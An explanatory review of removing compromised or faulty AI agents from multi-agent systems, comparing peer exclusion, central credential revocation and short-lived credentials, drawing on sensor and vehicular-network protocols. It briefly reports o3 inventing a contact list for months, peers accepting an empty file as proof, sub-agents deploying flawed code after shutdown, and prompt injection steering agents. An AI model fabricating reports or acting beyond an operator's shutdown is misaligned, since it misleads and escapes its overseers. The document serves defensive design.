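# Removing compromised AI agents from multi-agent systems: local exclusion by peers and central credential revocation

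## What it takes to remove a misbehaving agent

A multi-agent system is a group of programs, called agents, that divide up work and act on one another's messages. In current systems, a large language model usually drives each agent, choosing which tools it uses and what it sends to whom, on behalf of a person or company. Removing an agent means getting the other agents, and the services they all depend on, to stop accepting its messages and requests. An agent may need to be removed when it misbehaves, meaning that it sends false messages or takes actions nobody authorised, whether because an attacker has taken it over or because it has malfunctioned.

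Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, describes a case that involves most of the difficulties of removing an agent. A coding assistant has to patch a company's software. It acts as an orchestrator, an agent that coordinates others, and starts 50 sub-agents. It passes part of its own authority to each (delegation), so that they can all write to the code repositories, the build system and the servers that run the finished software. Midway through, the orchestrator begins to hallucinate and produces patches with security flaws. The operator shuts it down, but each sub-agent holds an access token that is valid for an hour, so the sub-agents keep committing, building and deploying bad code until their tokens expire.

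The scenario is hypothetical, and Deochake, who works for the security company SentinelOne, uses it to motivate a new protocol. But the gap is well known. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report written for the Australian government, lists sub-agents that keep running after their supervisor has stopped among the failures that can occur even when one organisation owns every agent.

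### Credentials, and what a verifier checks

The sub-agents could carry on because the services they called checked their credentials and accepted them as valid. A credential is data that proves who an agent is or what it may do. Many credentials rest on a pair of keys, which are two large, mathematically related numbers. The agent keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. It uses the private key to compute a signature over a message, and anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't show who that holder is, so a certificate links the public key to a name. A certificate is a small file containing the name, the public key and an expiry date, signed by a certificate authority, an organisation whose own public key the other parties already have and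 trust.

An access token gives an agent permission to use a resource. The server that controls access to the resource issues the token, which lists what the agent may do (write to this repository, read that mailbox) and until when. Many are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from whoever presents them. Agents now use both identity credentials and access tokens. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the relevant standards, describes identity documents for agents that are either X.509 certificates, the format websites use, or signed tokens. For access to tools, the survey points to OAuth 2.1, a common standard for delegated access on the web.

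The verifier is the agent or service that must accept or refuse a request. It checks that the signature matches the public key, that an authority it trusts issued the certificate or token, that the credential has not expired, and that the permission covers the requested action. A careful verifier also checks whether the credential has been revoked, meaning declared invalid before its expiry date. The verifier can make the other checks using the credential, the request and its own clock, but it depends on someone else to learn of a revocation.

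None of these checks catches an agent that misbehaves with its own valid credential, as both compromised and faulty agents do. An agent is compromised when an attacker controls it. The attacker may steal the agent's key, or leave the key in place and steer the agent. *New Strategies for Revocation in Ad-Hoc Networks* (Moore, Clulow and colleagues, 2007) gives an example of key theft in a military sensor network, a set of small radio devices (nodes) scattered over an area. The enemy takes a node apart, extracts its keys and puts a hostile node in its place. An attacker can steer an agent by prompt injection, for instance, planting instructions in a web page or an email that the language model follows when the agent reads the text.

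An agent can misbehave without any attacker being involved. OpenAI's o3 had a genuine account throughout its time in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. In mid-2025, o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another agent to look it up. According to Reid and colleagues, the operators banned o3 from the platform after months of such inventions.

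A verifier can't tell a compromised agent from a faulty one, but the effect of shutting the agent down depends on who holds its key. If the agent is faulty, or an attacker is steering it through prompt injection, the operator still holds the key, and stopping the process stops the key from being used. A thief who has copied the key can keep using it from another machine. Deochake concedes that no credential system can revoke a stolen key without some channel to the verifiers.

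Tighter permissions help only up to a point. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes a test for systems of language-model agents: an agent should be unable to exceed its delegated authority even if an attacker controls all of its output. Common practice falls well short of this, since agent frameworks issue long-lived bearer credentials and delegate to sub-agents without narrowing their permissions. But narrower permissions would not have protected the codebase in Deochake's case. An agent that patches software needs permission to change it, and that same permission lets it apply a harmful patch. Preventing further harm then requires someone to notice what the agent is doing and cut it off.

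### Detecting, deciding and carrying out

Moore and colleagues divide the removal of a bad node into three stages: detecting the misbehaviour, deciding whether to revoke, and putting the decision into effect, which they call "implementing punishment". They wrote about sensor and other ad-hoc networks, which form without fixed infrastructure, but the division fits software agents just as well. In the coding case, the operator completed the first two stages but failed at the third.

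Either peers or an authority can detect a misbehaving agent. In a radio network, the neighbours are often best placed to do so, because they can overhear whether a node forwards the messages it should, while a distant base station cannot. An authority that sees the whole system can detect other problems. Reid and colleagues give the example of a marketplace operator that watches for sellers' pricing agents raising their prices in step, a pattern that may be hard to establish from inside any one seller's system. Peers can also miss problems close to them. When o3 asked for its imaginary list, the other agent created an empty file with a fitting name, and every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for four days while humans repeatedly told them that there was nothing to find.

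The decision to remove an agent can be made by its peers or by a central authority. Peers typically decide by a vote among the nodes that share a key with the suspect, which is removed once the votes pass a threshold. An authority weighs the reports it receives and rules on them. Moore and colleagues point to a weakness in the second arrangement. If node A accuses node B of giving inconsistent statements about its location, and B denies it, a trusted base station can conclude only that one of the two is misbehaving. An authority may therefore have full power to remove an agent but lack grounds for choosing which one. Moore and colleagues give the problem of what counts as proof as one of the main reasons why deciding whether to punish a node is harder than punishing it.

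Peers remove a suspect by no longer dealing with it. Sensor nodes delete the keys they share with it, blacklist it or route their traffic around it. This is called local exclusion when nearby agents do it without an authority. The suspect's credential remains formally valid, so a verifier that has not been told of the exclusion will still accept it. An authority revokes the credential itself, for example by adding it to a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed list that verifiers download and check.

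Local exclusion and central revocation can be combined. In one scheme that Moore and colleagues describe, a single node detects the misbehaviour and decides on removal, and a base station only confirms that the node was entitled to make the accusation and passes the decision on. Even the most centralised revocation depends on each service checking whether a credential has been revoked.

Removing an agent also requires identifying it. Many copies of one language model may be running at once for different users, and usually only one of them needs to be removed. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes identifiers for individual running instances, partly so that others can act against the particular agent causing harm. The paper notes that OAuth tokens cannot do this, because a token belongs to one service and doesn't link an agent's activity across services or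 a sub-agent to the agent that created it. Shared accounts add to the problem, because revoking the credential of an account used by ten agents stops all ten.

### The exposure window

The time from an agent's first misbehaviour until verifiers stop accepting it is the exposure window. The three stages split it into three parts:

exposure window = time to detect + time to decide + time for the decision to reach verifiers

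Suppose each of the 50 coding sub-agents makes one change a minute. A monitor flags the bad patches after 10 minutes, and the operator takes 5 minutes to confirm the problem. In the worst case, the sub-agents received their tokens just before the shutdown, so the tokens stay valid for another 60 minutes. The sub-agents then make 3,750 changes over 75 minutes, 3,000 of them after the operator decided to stop them. A monitor twice as fast would have prevented 250 changes, compared with 2,750 for tokens that lasted 5 minutes.

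*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) gives the general formula for that last part. An agent whose credential simply runs out, with nobody telling the verifiers earlier, can carry out

V = v × TTL

unauthorised operations, where v is the number of operations it performs per unit of time and TTL ("time to live") is the lifetime of the credential. In the paper's example an agent makes 47 unauthorised calls after the authority has revoked its credential. The formula is simple, but it explains why lifetimes that were tolerable for human users can be too long for software. Deochake puts the usual lifetime of OAuth access tokens at 15 to 60 minutes and that of short-lived certificates at 5 to 15. A person can do only so much damage in a quarter of an hour.

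Figures of this kind cover only the time after revocation. In Deochake's protocol, credentials lapse unless a parent agent keeps renewing them. Its recommended setting cuts the last part of the window from 60 minutes to 40 seconds, a factor of 90, but in the example above it would shorten the whole window from 75 minutes to just under 16, a factor of less than 5. That is still a large gain, but nearly all the remaining exposure would come from detection and decision, which no credential scheme can speed up.

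### One operator or many

Removal is easiest when a single organisation runs all the agents, an arrangement that Reid and colleagues call singular governance. The operator can stop the offending process, whatever its credential permits, without first convincing anyone outside the organisation. Ordinary safeguards can deal with orphaned sub-agents, but the operator has to build them in beforehand: an orchestrator that passes its own shutdown on to every agent it started, a maximum lifespan for each agent, and a cap on how many may run at once. A hijacked orchestrator might never send the shutdown signal, in which case its sub-agents would have to be stopped by the lifespan limit.

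Under what Reid and colleagues call federated governance, agents from several organisations share an environment and a set of rules, as sellers do in an online marketplace. No participant can stop another's process, but it can refuse that agent's requests and complain to the agent's owner or to the marketplace, which may have the power to suspend the agent. The evidence for a complaint is often scattered, because each organisation keeps its own logs and the records are not linked unless the participants have arranged for it. In open environments, agents deal with strangers over public infrastructure, without a marketplace to oversee them. Nobody has the authority to issue identities to every agent or to order a shutdown, and an agent with a bad record can present itself as a new one. Reid and colleagues add that without a central provider in contact with everyone who might check a credential,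 there is no reliable way to tell them all that it has become invalid.

Most deployments today are easy cases. Reid and colleagues report, based on conversations with companies in mid-2026, that organisations rarely connect agents to one another deliberately. The exception they name is coding tools that start worker agents, much as in Deochake's scenario. But a company can end up in the harder situation unintentionally if it builds a service agent for human customers and some of them send their own agents.

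### Three answers, and where they came from

There are three main views on how to organise removal. One is that peers should report suspects to each other and ignore them. Another is that a central authority should revoke credentials, with all verifiers accepting its decisions. The third is that credentials should expire after a short time unless someone renews them, so that an agent drops out when the renewals stop.

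The early protocols for removing misbehaving nodes came from sensor and vehicular networks, whose designers could not rely on reaching a central authority. Moore and colleagues rejected revocation lists and certificate authorities as unsuited to ad-hoc networks because the devices organised themselves, moved around and had little memory, and at most a minority could produce digital signatures. An attacker could also capture a node and use its keys, so the network needed a way to expel its own members.

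The stakes were higher with cars, because a malicious or faulty device sending inaccurate messages could trigger accidents, as Moore, Raya and colleagues (2008) warned in *Fast exclusion of errant devices from vehicular networks*. Raya, Papadimitratos and colleagues (2007), in *Eviction of Misbehaving and Faulty Nodes in Vehicular Networks*, observed that no infrastructure covered the whole road network, so a car might wait unacceptably long for the latest revocations from a central authority. Papadimitratos, Mezzour and Hubaux studied how to deliver revocation lists through roadside radio units, which were sparse, had limited bandwidth and had more urgent things to transmit. To avoid the wait for central revocation, the 2008 paper proposed that vehicles decide locally whether to exclude a device.

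Agents built on language models mostly run on servers that can easily compute signatures and are usually online, so the case against central revocation is weaker for them than for a car on an empty road, at least while the network is working. Peer protocols also offer them less protection. Moore and colleagues assumed that an attacker could compromise only a small minority of nodes, and that something, such as a cost of entry, would contain Sybil attacks, in which one party gains influence by creating many false identities. Somebody has to build or capture a physical sensor node, whereas another software agent costs almost nothing to create. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million registered agents to only about 17,000 people.

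## The case for a central revoking authority

The argument for central revocation starts from the danger of letting agents expel one another. If a set number of accusations can remove an agent, an attacker who controls that many agents or false identities can remove an honest one. A central authority instead treats accusations as evidence to weigh. It is accountable for its decision, which every verifier then applies.

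In the scheme Raya and colleagues designed for vehicular networks, only the certificate authority may revoke a certificate. They rejected earlier proposals in which an improvised coalition of nodes took over the authority's role, because a small group of attackers could then accuse and revoke legitimate vehicles. Under their LEAVE protocol, cars that detect false messages warn their neighbours, who may ignore the sender while it is nearby. Attackers who outnumber the honest cars in one place can still get a vehicle ignored, but only by the cars around it and only while those cars remain in contact with it.

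Raya and colleagues also wanted someone to be accountable. Public offices already register vehicles and identify their owners, and the researchers expected certificate authorities to work the same way, each managing the vehicles in one region. Such an authority can act in cases that neighbours could never detect, such as a car that sends accurate messages but whose owner has failed to renew its registration. AI agents need revoking for similar reasons. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, list the completion of a task, a leaked credential and a change of model or prompt among the events that should trigger revocation. Other agents would see no misbehaviour in any of these cases.

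Central revocation's resistance to collusion depends on how the authority decides which agents to revoke. Raya and colleagues let the authority rely partly or wholly on evidence that neighbours send in, and they leave the decision procedure out of their paper because it raises legal and policy questions. An authority that revoked any car accused by ten others would be as easy to manipulate as a local vote. To be harder to manipulate, the authority has to check the accusations against something the accusers don't control.

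### Ordering a vehicle to erase its keys

When the authority decides to revoke a vehicle, it first tries to disable the vehicle itself. Raya and colleagues assume that every vehicle contains a trusted component, tamper-resistant hardware that stores the vehicle's keys and computes all its signatures. The vehicle's main computer can send this component messages to sign but can't read the keys.

To create a revocation order, the authority encrypts the car's identity with the car's public key, adds a timestamp and signs the result. The signature and timestamp let the car's trusted component, and the roadside radio units that forward the order, confirm that it is genuine and recent. If the authority knows where the car is, it sends the order to the nearest roadside unit. Otherwise it tries several units around the car's last known positions, and if that fails it can use a low-speed radio broadcast.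 On receiving the order, the trusted component erases its keys and stops signing. It returns a signed acknowledgement when the car next comes within range of a roadside unit.

With this method, no other car has to learn of the revocation. A car without keys can't produce valid signatures, so the others ignore its messages under the rules they already follow. The method also rules out copied keys, if the hardware works as assumed.

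But the order has to pass through the car it will disable, and an attacker who controls the car's communications can block it before it reaches the trusted component. The authority then receives no acknowledgement and concludes that the attempt has failed. It also receives no acknowledgement from a car that has merely been out of radio range, so it can't distinguish an attack from a lost connection. In either case, it falls back on notifying everyone else.

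### Lists, queries and Bloom filters

An authority can inform verifiers through a certificate revocation list (CRL) or through status queries. With a CRL, each verifier checks credentials against the copy it last downloaded. This is fast and works without a connection, but it misses any revocation issued since the download. With a status query, the verifier asks a server about a credential before accepting it. The answer is current, but each check takes a round trip over the network and fails if the server is unreachable. Raya and colleagues chose lists for cars, judging queries impractical because cars meet briefly and often have no connection.

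A certificate revocation list (CRL) grows with the network, and radio capacity is scarce. Ordinary compression hardly helps, because certificate identifiers contain little repetition for it to remove. Raya and colleagues therefore had the authority broadcast the list as a Bloom filter, a compact structure for testing whether an item belongs to a set, which occasionally produces a match for an item that isn't in the set.

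The filter is a row of m bits, all set to 0 at the start. To add a revoked certificate, the authority puts it through k hash functions, each of which gives a position between 1 and m, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. A car that receives a certificate computes the same k positions. If any of those bits is 0, the certificate is not on the list. If all are 1, the car treats the certificate as revoked. The filter never misses a revoked certificate, since the authority has set all of its bits. But other entries may by chance have set all k bits of a valid certificate, and the car will then wrongly reject it.

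With L revoked certificates in the filter, the probability of this error is

p = (1 − (1 − 1/m)^(kL))^k ≈ (1 − e^(−kL/m))^k

The term (1 − 1/m)^(kL) is the chance that a particular bit is still 0 after the authority has set kL bits at random positions. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that the bit is 1, and a false match needs k such bits. Suppose the filter has 10 bits for each revoked certificate. The best number of hash functions is then ln 2 × 10, or about 7, and

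p ≈ (1 − e^(−0.7))^7 ≈ 0.0082

The filter would wrongly flag about 0.82% of valid certificates. Every car uses the same filter and hash functions, so all of them would reject the same valid ones for as long as the entries that cause the matches remain on the list. The authority could reduce the harm by testing its valid certificates against the filter before publishing it and replacing those that match.

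Raya and colleagues chose a filter of 20 kilobytes with 10 hash functions, which a 6-megabit channel can transmit in about 27 milliseconds. According to the formula, a filter of that size wrongly flags fewer than 0.01% of valid certificates when it holds 8,000 revocations, about 1% when it holds 16,000 and about 23% when it holds 32,000. An authority that kept the size fixed as revocations increased would eventually block much of the honest traffic.

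### From a report to a revocation in the US design

*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes much more fully how a central authority could handle reports. V2X, or "vehicle-to-everything", is the exchange of radio messages among vehicles and roadside equipment. Crash Avoidance Metrics Partners developed the system under an agreement with the US Department of Transportation. At full scale, it was designed to serve 300 million vehicles and issue about 300 billion certificates a year. The largest certificate system that its designers knew of, run for payment cards, issued fewer than 10 billion. An early version had run in a field trial, the Safety Pilot Model Deployment. In 2018 the full design was moving from research to proof of concept and was next intended for use in the department's Connected Vehicle Pilot Program.

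Each car needs many certificates to protect privacy. A car broadcasts its position, speed and recent path up to ten times a second and signs each message. If it always used the same certificate, anyone with enough receivers could track it. The system therefore gives each car at least 20 certificates a week, none containing a real-world identifier, and the car switches between them, for example every five minutes.

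A misbehaving car is harder to remove when it holds many certificates. Reports about it may name different certificates, and it may carry up to three years' supply, or 3,120 at 20 a week. The certificates also weaken any vote among neighbours. Brecht and colleagues point out that a single compromised device could use its simultaneously valid certificates for a Sybil attack. Its neighbours couldn't tell 20 accusers from one car with 20 certificates, but the central authority can find out.

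Suppose a car broadcasts a position three metres to the left of its true one, causing oncoming vehicles to warn their drivers of a collision. A vehicle that notices the error stores the false messages and compiles a report containing them, their certificates, and its own certificate and signature. It encrypts the report for the misbehaviour authority, which decides on revocation. A registration authority first shuffles the report with those from other vehicles so that the misbehaviour authority can't reconstruct the reporter's route.

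As other vehicles report the same car, the misbehaviour authority's detection algorithms select certificates for further investigation. The authority receives reports from the whole system, which no single car does. But Brecht and colleagues leave the algorithms to other research, and the report format was still unfinished. Their design is therefore better evidence that a central body can gather and connect accusations than that it can judge them correctly.

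During the investigation, the misbehaviour authority has to establish whether several suspicious certificates belong to the same car. It first asks the pseudonym certificate authority, which issued the certificates, for the encrypted values stored with each one. It then sends the values from two certificates to a linkage authority, which has the information to compare them and can simply answer yes or no. Brecht and colleagues recommend that both authorities require signed requests, limit how many they answer and keep logs for regular audits. The same kind of query could show whether a set of accusations came from one vehicle.

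If the investigation confirms the misbehaviour, the misbehaviour authority sends the registration authority a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the request that led to the offending certificate. The registration authority uses the hash to find the car's long-term enrolment certificate and blacklists it, so that the car gets no new certificates. It doesn't tell the misbehaviour authority which enrolment certificate it was, but it does pass on identifiers that two linkage authorities can use to look up the car's secret data. The misbehaviour authority publishes part of that data on a signed CRL, which lets other vehicles recognise the car's existing certificates as revoked.

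A single body decides on revocation, but it needs the pseudonym certificate authority, the registration authority and both linkage authorities to carry out the decision. The design requires separate organisations to hold the records that could be combined to track a car. A group of electors can also vote to replace the root certificate authority at the top of the system. Central revocation can therefore provide one binding decision without giving one organisation access to all the records.

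### How one list entry cancels thousands of certificates

The entry on the CRL works through linkage values, which are numbers that the system places in every certificate. Each of the two linkage authorities picks a random 128-bit number for the car, called a seed, and computes a new seed from it every week:

s(i) = H(a, s(i − 1))

Here i is the week, a is the linkage authority's identifier and H is a one-way hash function, which is easy to compute forwards but infeasible to reverse. From the week's seed, each authority computes a separate value p(i, j) for certificate number j, using a standard encryption algorithm. The pseudonym certificate authority combines the two results,

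v(i, j) = p₁(i, j) ⊕ p₂(i, j)

and puts v(i, j) into the certificate. The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive-or, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Neither linkage authority can recognise the car's certificates on its own, because each knows only one of the two inputs.

To revoke the car from week i onwards, the misbehaviour authority publishes that week's two seeds. Every vehicle that receives the list uses the seeds to calculate the week's 20 linkage values and rejects any certificate that contains one of them. The following week, it hashes both seeds and calculates the next 20. It can't calculate the values for earlier weeks, so the certificates that the car used before its revocation remain unlinkable. One entry can thus revoke up to 3,120 certificates. The method is also far less likely than a Bloom filter to reject an innocent car's certificate. Brecht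 and colleagues estimate that, if fewer than 1% of vehicles are revoked, a collision between linkage values would have a practical effect less than once in 100 years.

Even so, the list can outgrow the vehicles' memory. The design assumes that every device can store at least 10,000 entries, which take up about 400 kilobytes and would cover one in 30,000 of the 300 million vehicles. If 1% of the vehicles were revoked, the list would have 3 million entries and take up about 120 megabytes. Brecht and colleagues propose tagging entries, for example by location or severity, so that a device with little storage can keep the ones that matter most to it. The authority's decision binds every verifier in principle, but a vehicle that has discarded an entry will go on accepting the revoked car's messages, possibly until the car's supply of certificates runs out.

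### Revoking an AI agent's access

AI agents seldom face these limits on storage and radio capacity, and companies already run the central services that revocation requires. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, concludes that existing standards work well when agents use tools within one organisation. There, the identity provider, which logs users in and confirms their identity to other software, can do the same for agents. The white paper recommends that tool servers let a central service decide on access instead of writing their own rules, so that administrators can set one policy and withdraw an agent's permissions in one place.

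Some credentials are easier to revoke than others. Surapani and colleagues note that static API keys, which are fixed passwords for software, have to be revoked by hand and that this happens irregularly. OAuth has a revocation endpoint, an address where an authorised party can send a request to cancel a token. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) explains that somebody must then notify the services that might accept the token.

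A service can avoid depending on that news by checking with the issuer that the token is still valid, a query that OAuth calls introspection. If it checks on every request, a revocation takes effect at the next one, but the checks add delay. If each check took 50 milliseconds, an agent making 1,000 calls one after another would spend 50 seconds waiting. Services can save time by caching each result for a while, but during that time they will accept a token that the issuer has already revoked.

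Identity providers can also notify other services of a revocation without waiting to be asked. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines how one service sends signed notices of security events to others, either by pushing them or by holding them until the receiver collects them. A companion standard, CAEP, defines the events, such as the revocation of a session. South also describes OpenID Provider Commands, a protocol that lets an identity provider directly order another service to end an account's session. The white paper describes these as emerging solutions and revocation along chains of delegated tokens as largely unsolved.

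Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested whether an agent has lost access once a revocation notice is delivered. They used Keycloak, an open-source identity server, and eight gateways that stored agents' permissions and controlled access to a file service and a database. Two receivers accepted the revocation notices, and each passed them on to four gateways. When everything worked, the gateways refused all 225 test calls made after a revocation. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the notice, so delivery looked successful from the identity server's side, but its four gateways let through all 112 calls assigned to them.

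The result shows that an acknowledgement can be misleading, and it was the same in all 60 repetitions across two separately built systems. It doesn't show how often such faults occur in practice, because the researchers chose which connection to cut and which calls went to which gateway. In a further test with a live agent driven by the language model GPT-4.1 mini, the same kind of fault allowed 344 calls after revocation, which made 145 changes to files and databases.

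A receiver's acknowledgement confirms only that the message arrived. The acknowledgement in the vehicle protocol of Raya and colleagues is more informative because it comes from the component that erased the keys. Liu and colleagues propose calling a revocation complete only when every gateway on a fixed list has confirmed that it now refuses the credential, and independent checks of the files and databases have found no further changes by the agent during a set period.

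### Suspending an agent and retiring it

South warns that an agent whose tokens have been cancelled can keep its registration with the identity provider and its trust relationships, which leaves a dormant threat. For agents that are compromised or no longer needed, the white paper therefore recommends de-provisioning, the permanent removal of the identity. The identity provider deletes the agent and signals every connected service to remove it from its access lists, and the organisation transfers or shuts down any resources the agent owned. The deletion could use SCIM, a standard for creating and removing employees' accounts across many applications, but the extension of SCIM to agents was still an experimental draft in October 2025.

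Surapani and colleagues recommend four states for an agent (registered, active, suspended and retired) so that revoking an agent doesn't delete the records of what it did. An organisation can follow both this recommendation and South's advice by deleting a retired agent's permissions but keeping its history. An operator can suspend a suspect agent while investigating it, then restore it if the suspicion proves wrong. The US vehicle design described by Brecht and colleagues has no comparable state. It provides no way to undo a revocation, and a revoked device has to repeat the secure set-up it went through when new.

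### Registries, and who may order a removal

A central registry for agents doesn't have to give its operator the power to judge them. In *SAGA*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) built and tested a system in which users register their agents with a central Provider. The Provider stores each agent's address and keys, and its owner's rules on who may contact it. To contact another agent, an agent gets a one-time key from the Provider and uses it to get a token from the other agent. The two then communicate directly until the token expires or reaches its request limit. A user who suspects abuse can deactivate an agent so that others can no longer find it. The Provider takes no part in conversations already under way, so the limits on existing tokens determine how long a compromised agent can continue them.

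In SAGA, users can deactivate only their own agents. This prevents hostile agents, however many there are, from expelling an innocent one, but it leaves open who would act against a malicious agent whose owner wants to keep it running. Other users can block it from contacting their agents, which amounts to local exclusion with the help of a central registry. Syros and colleagues also assume that the Provider follows the protocol, and *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) examines what happens if it doesn't. The public registries that South describes for tool servers have the narrower purpose of helping agents discover tools.

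Organisations that share no identity provider have no common authority to revoke an agent's credentials. Reid and colleagues find that the technical standards for portable agent credentials are mature but that no widely trusted body issues them. They compare this to the situation of websites before Let's Encrypt, a free, automated certificate authority that came into almost universal use. No single party has the standing or the funding to build an equivalent for agents, and a revocation binds only the verifiers that recognise its issuer.

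## The case for exclusion by peers

Agents that recognise no common authority can still protect themselves from a misbehaving agent by ignoring it. Researchers who favour local exclusion argue that this is often the right first response even where an authority exists, because neighbours are the first to see the misbehaviour and suffer from it. Raya and colleagues give the example of a car that receives a traffic-jam warning while driving fast through the supposedly jammed stretch. The car's own speed shows that the warning is false, while the authority has no such measurement and has to work from reports.

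The neighbours also have very little time. Two cars approaching each other, each travelling at 100 km/h and with a radio range of 300 metres, stay in contact for about 11 seconds. A misbehaving car that sends a safety message every 0.3 seconds can send more than 30 false ones in that time. Moore and colleagues point out that an authority needs longer than that, because it has to collect evidence and settle disputed claims first.

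Ignoring an agent takes less effort than revoking its credential, because its neighbours don't have to get an order through to the agent's hardware or update every verifier in the system. But ignoring the agent protects them only against harm that reaches them through its messages. In Deochake's scenario, the faulty sub-agents wrote directly to the company's repositories, and they could have kept doing so while every other agent ignored them.

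Neighbours must also decide which accusations to believe, since a compromised agent can accuse an honest one. Some protocols wait for several accusers to agree. Others act on a single accusation but penalise the accuser for making it.

### Voting with shares of a secret

Chan, Perrig and Song (2003), in *Random Key Predistribution Schemes for Sensor Networks*, proposed a vote for sensor nodes that are too weak to use public-key signatures. It relies on secret sharing, a way of dividing a number among several holders so that only a large enough group can recover it. Three points determine a parabola, while infinitely many parabolas pass through any two. A network's owner can therefore choose a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and give each holder one other point on the curve. Any three holders can then calculate the number by combining their points, but two can't.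 Requiring more than three holders takes a more complicated curve.

As Moore and colleagues describe the scheme, a vote to remove node A works as follows:

1. Before deployment, the network's owner creates a revocation secret for A and divides it into shares. Every node that has a pre-assigned key in common with A receives one share, which makes it one of A's voters. It also receives a check value, which the owner gets by hashing the secret twice.
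2. A voter that detects A misbehaving reveals its share.
3. Once enough voters have done so, a node reconstructs the secret, hashes it once and broadcasts the result.
4. Each voter hashes the broadcast value again. If the result matches the check value, the voter deletes the key that it shares with A.

A node can't fake the outcome without enough shares or a way to reverse the hash function. It can't invent votes either, because each share comes with data that ties it to the owner's original set.

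Shares stay revealed, so a few mistaken accusations spread over several years would count as much as the same number made in one hour. To prevent this, the owner divides the network's lifetime into sessions and creates a separate secret for each, so that a share counts only in its own session. This takes a lot of memory. With 60 voters per node and 100 sessions, each node would have to store 6,000 shares, plus the data for checking other nodes' votes.

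Also, only the voters stop dealing with A after the vote. Other nodes may have set up keys with A later, through an intermediary. Without the check value, these nodes can't verify the vote, so they keep dealing with A. Moore and colleagues propose giving every node the check values, stored more compactly.

AI agents on servers could sign their votes and would not need this mechanism. The fixed list of voters might still be worth copying. An attacker who creates a thousand new identities after the network starts gains no votes, because the owner has already handed out the shares.

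### LEAVE: voting among passing cars

Cars can't use a fixed list of voters because their neighbours keep changing. In LEAVE, a protocol by Raya and colleagues, a car that detects false messages broadcasts a signed warning naming the sender. It repeats the warning at intervals while the false messages continue, so that newly arriving cars receive it too.

Each car that receives warnings keeps an accusation list and calculates an exclusion quotient for every suspect. It counts only cars within radio range of both the suspect and itself, since no others could both observe the suspect and report to it. For a suspect j, the quotient is

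Q(j) = (sum of the weights of j's accusers) / P(j)

where P(j) is the number of j's neighbours that the car has encountered. The weight of accuser i is

w(i) = 1 − A(i)/P(i)

where A(i) is the number of accusations against i, and P(i) is the number of i's neighbours. An accuser that nobody has accused has a weight of 1. If Q(j) is greater than 0.5, the car ignores j.

Suppose car M has ten neighbours and six of them accuse it. If nobody has accused any of the six, the quotient is 6/10 = 0.6, and cars that have heard the warnings ignore M. Now suppose that three of the accusers also have ten neighbours each, and that four of those neighbours have accused them. Their weight falls to 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. The quotient becomes

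Q(M) = (3 × 1 + 3 × 0.6)/10 = 0.48

and M stays. The discount has saved M from a narrow majority with three dubious members.

This is the right result if the three accusers are attackers. But if M is the attacker, its accomplices can rescue it by accusing the cars that accused it. Raya and colleagues consider a neighbourhood in which a fraction x of the cars are attackers and the two sides accuse each other throughout. An honest car then has a quotient of x², which exceeds the 0.5 needed for exclusion only once attackers make up about 71% of the neighbourhood. An attacker has a quotient of (1 − x)², so it can be excluded only while attackers make up less than about 29%. Between those two figures, the vote excludes nobody. An honest majority protects honest cars from exclusion, but it doesn't guarantee that the attackers are excluded.

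Once a suspect's quotient passes the threshold, the car adds it to a blacklist and broadcasts a "disregard" message carrying the signatures of four accusers. A car that has never met the suspect can then rely on this one message instead of gathering several warnings. Raya and colleagues found that including more than four signatures barely changed how many cars received sufficient warning. They advise a recipient to combine disregard messages until the signatures number more than half the cars in the neighbourhood. Moore and colleagues describe a simpler rule under which four signatures are enough, so attackers who can supply four signatures can have any car ignored. When a car next comes within range of a base station, it reports the suspect to the certificate authority.

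Raya and colleagues tested LEAVE in simulated traffic. In their city scenario and their mixed city and freeway scenario, the proportion of cars that ignored the attacker from its first message rose with traffic density and levelled off between 80% and 90%. In dense traffic, the other cars took less than 2 seconds to start ignoring it. Results were much worse on nearly empty roads, where there were few cars to pass on warnings. The simulation favoured the protocol because it contained only one attacker, which honest cars recognised without error anywhere within radio range.

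### Making the accuser give up its own place

Voting leaves a misbehaving node active until enough votes arrive. The node may never be removed if it keeps the number of nodes that see its misbehavior below the voting threshold. *Suicide for the Common Good* (Clulow and Moore, 2006) proposes letting a single node remove another by giving up its own membership too.

When node A detects node M misbehaving, it broadcasts a signed note containing both their identities. Every node that receives the note checks A's signature, then blacklists both A and M and deletes any keys it shares with them. This takes one signature by A, one broadcast across the network and one signature check by each recipient.

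The accusation is credible because the accuser gives up its own node to make it. An attacker can also send false notes, but it loses a node each time, so with ten nodes it can remove at most ten honest ones. If removal instead took ten votes, the same attacker could remove one honest node after another and keep all its own.

Clulow and Moore set five conditions for using the protocol:

1. An attacker gains less from removing one honest node than from keeping a malicious node in the network.
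2. Honest nodes share a common interest.
3. Accusers have no conclusive, unforgeable proof that others can check for themselves.
4. Two honest nodes are unlikely to accuse each other.
5. It is difficult to prevent malicious nodes from making false accusations.

An accuser with conclusive proof could publish it and stay in the network. In sensor networks, however, the evidence often convinces only the accuser. Suppose A and M share a secret key, and A receives a false message authenticated with that key. A knows that the message came from M, but A could also have produced it, so a third node cannot tell which of them did.

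The condition about the attacker's gain fails when some nodes matter much more than others. An attacker would sacrifice a cheap sensor to remove a base station. Clulow and Moore would forbid such trades and suggest that the protocol could require more than one sacrifice to remove a more valuable node.

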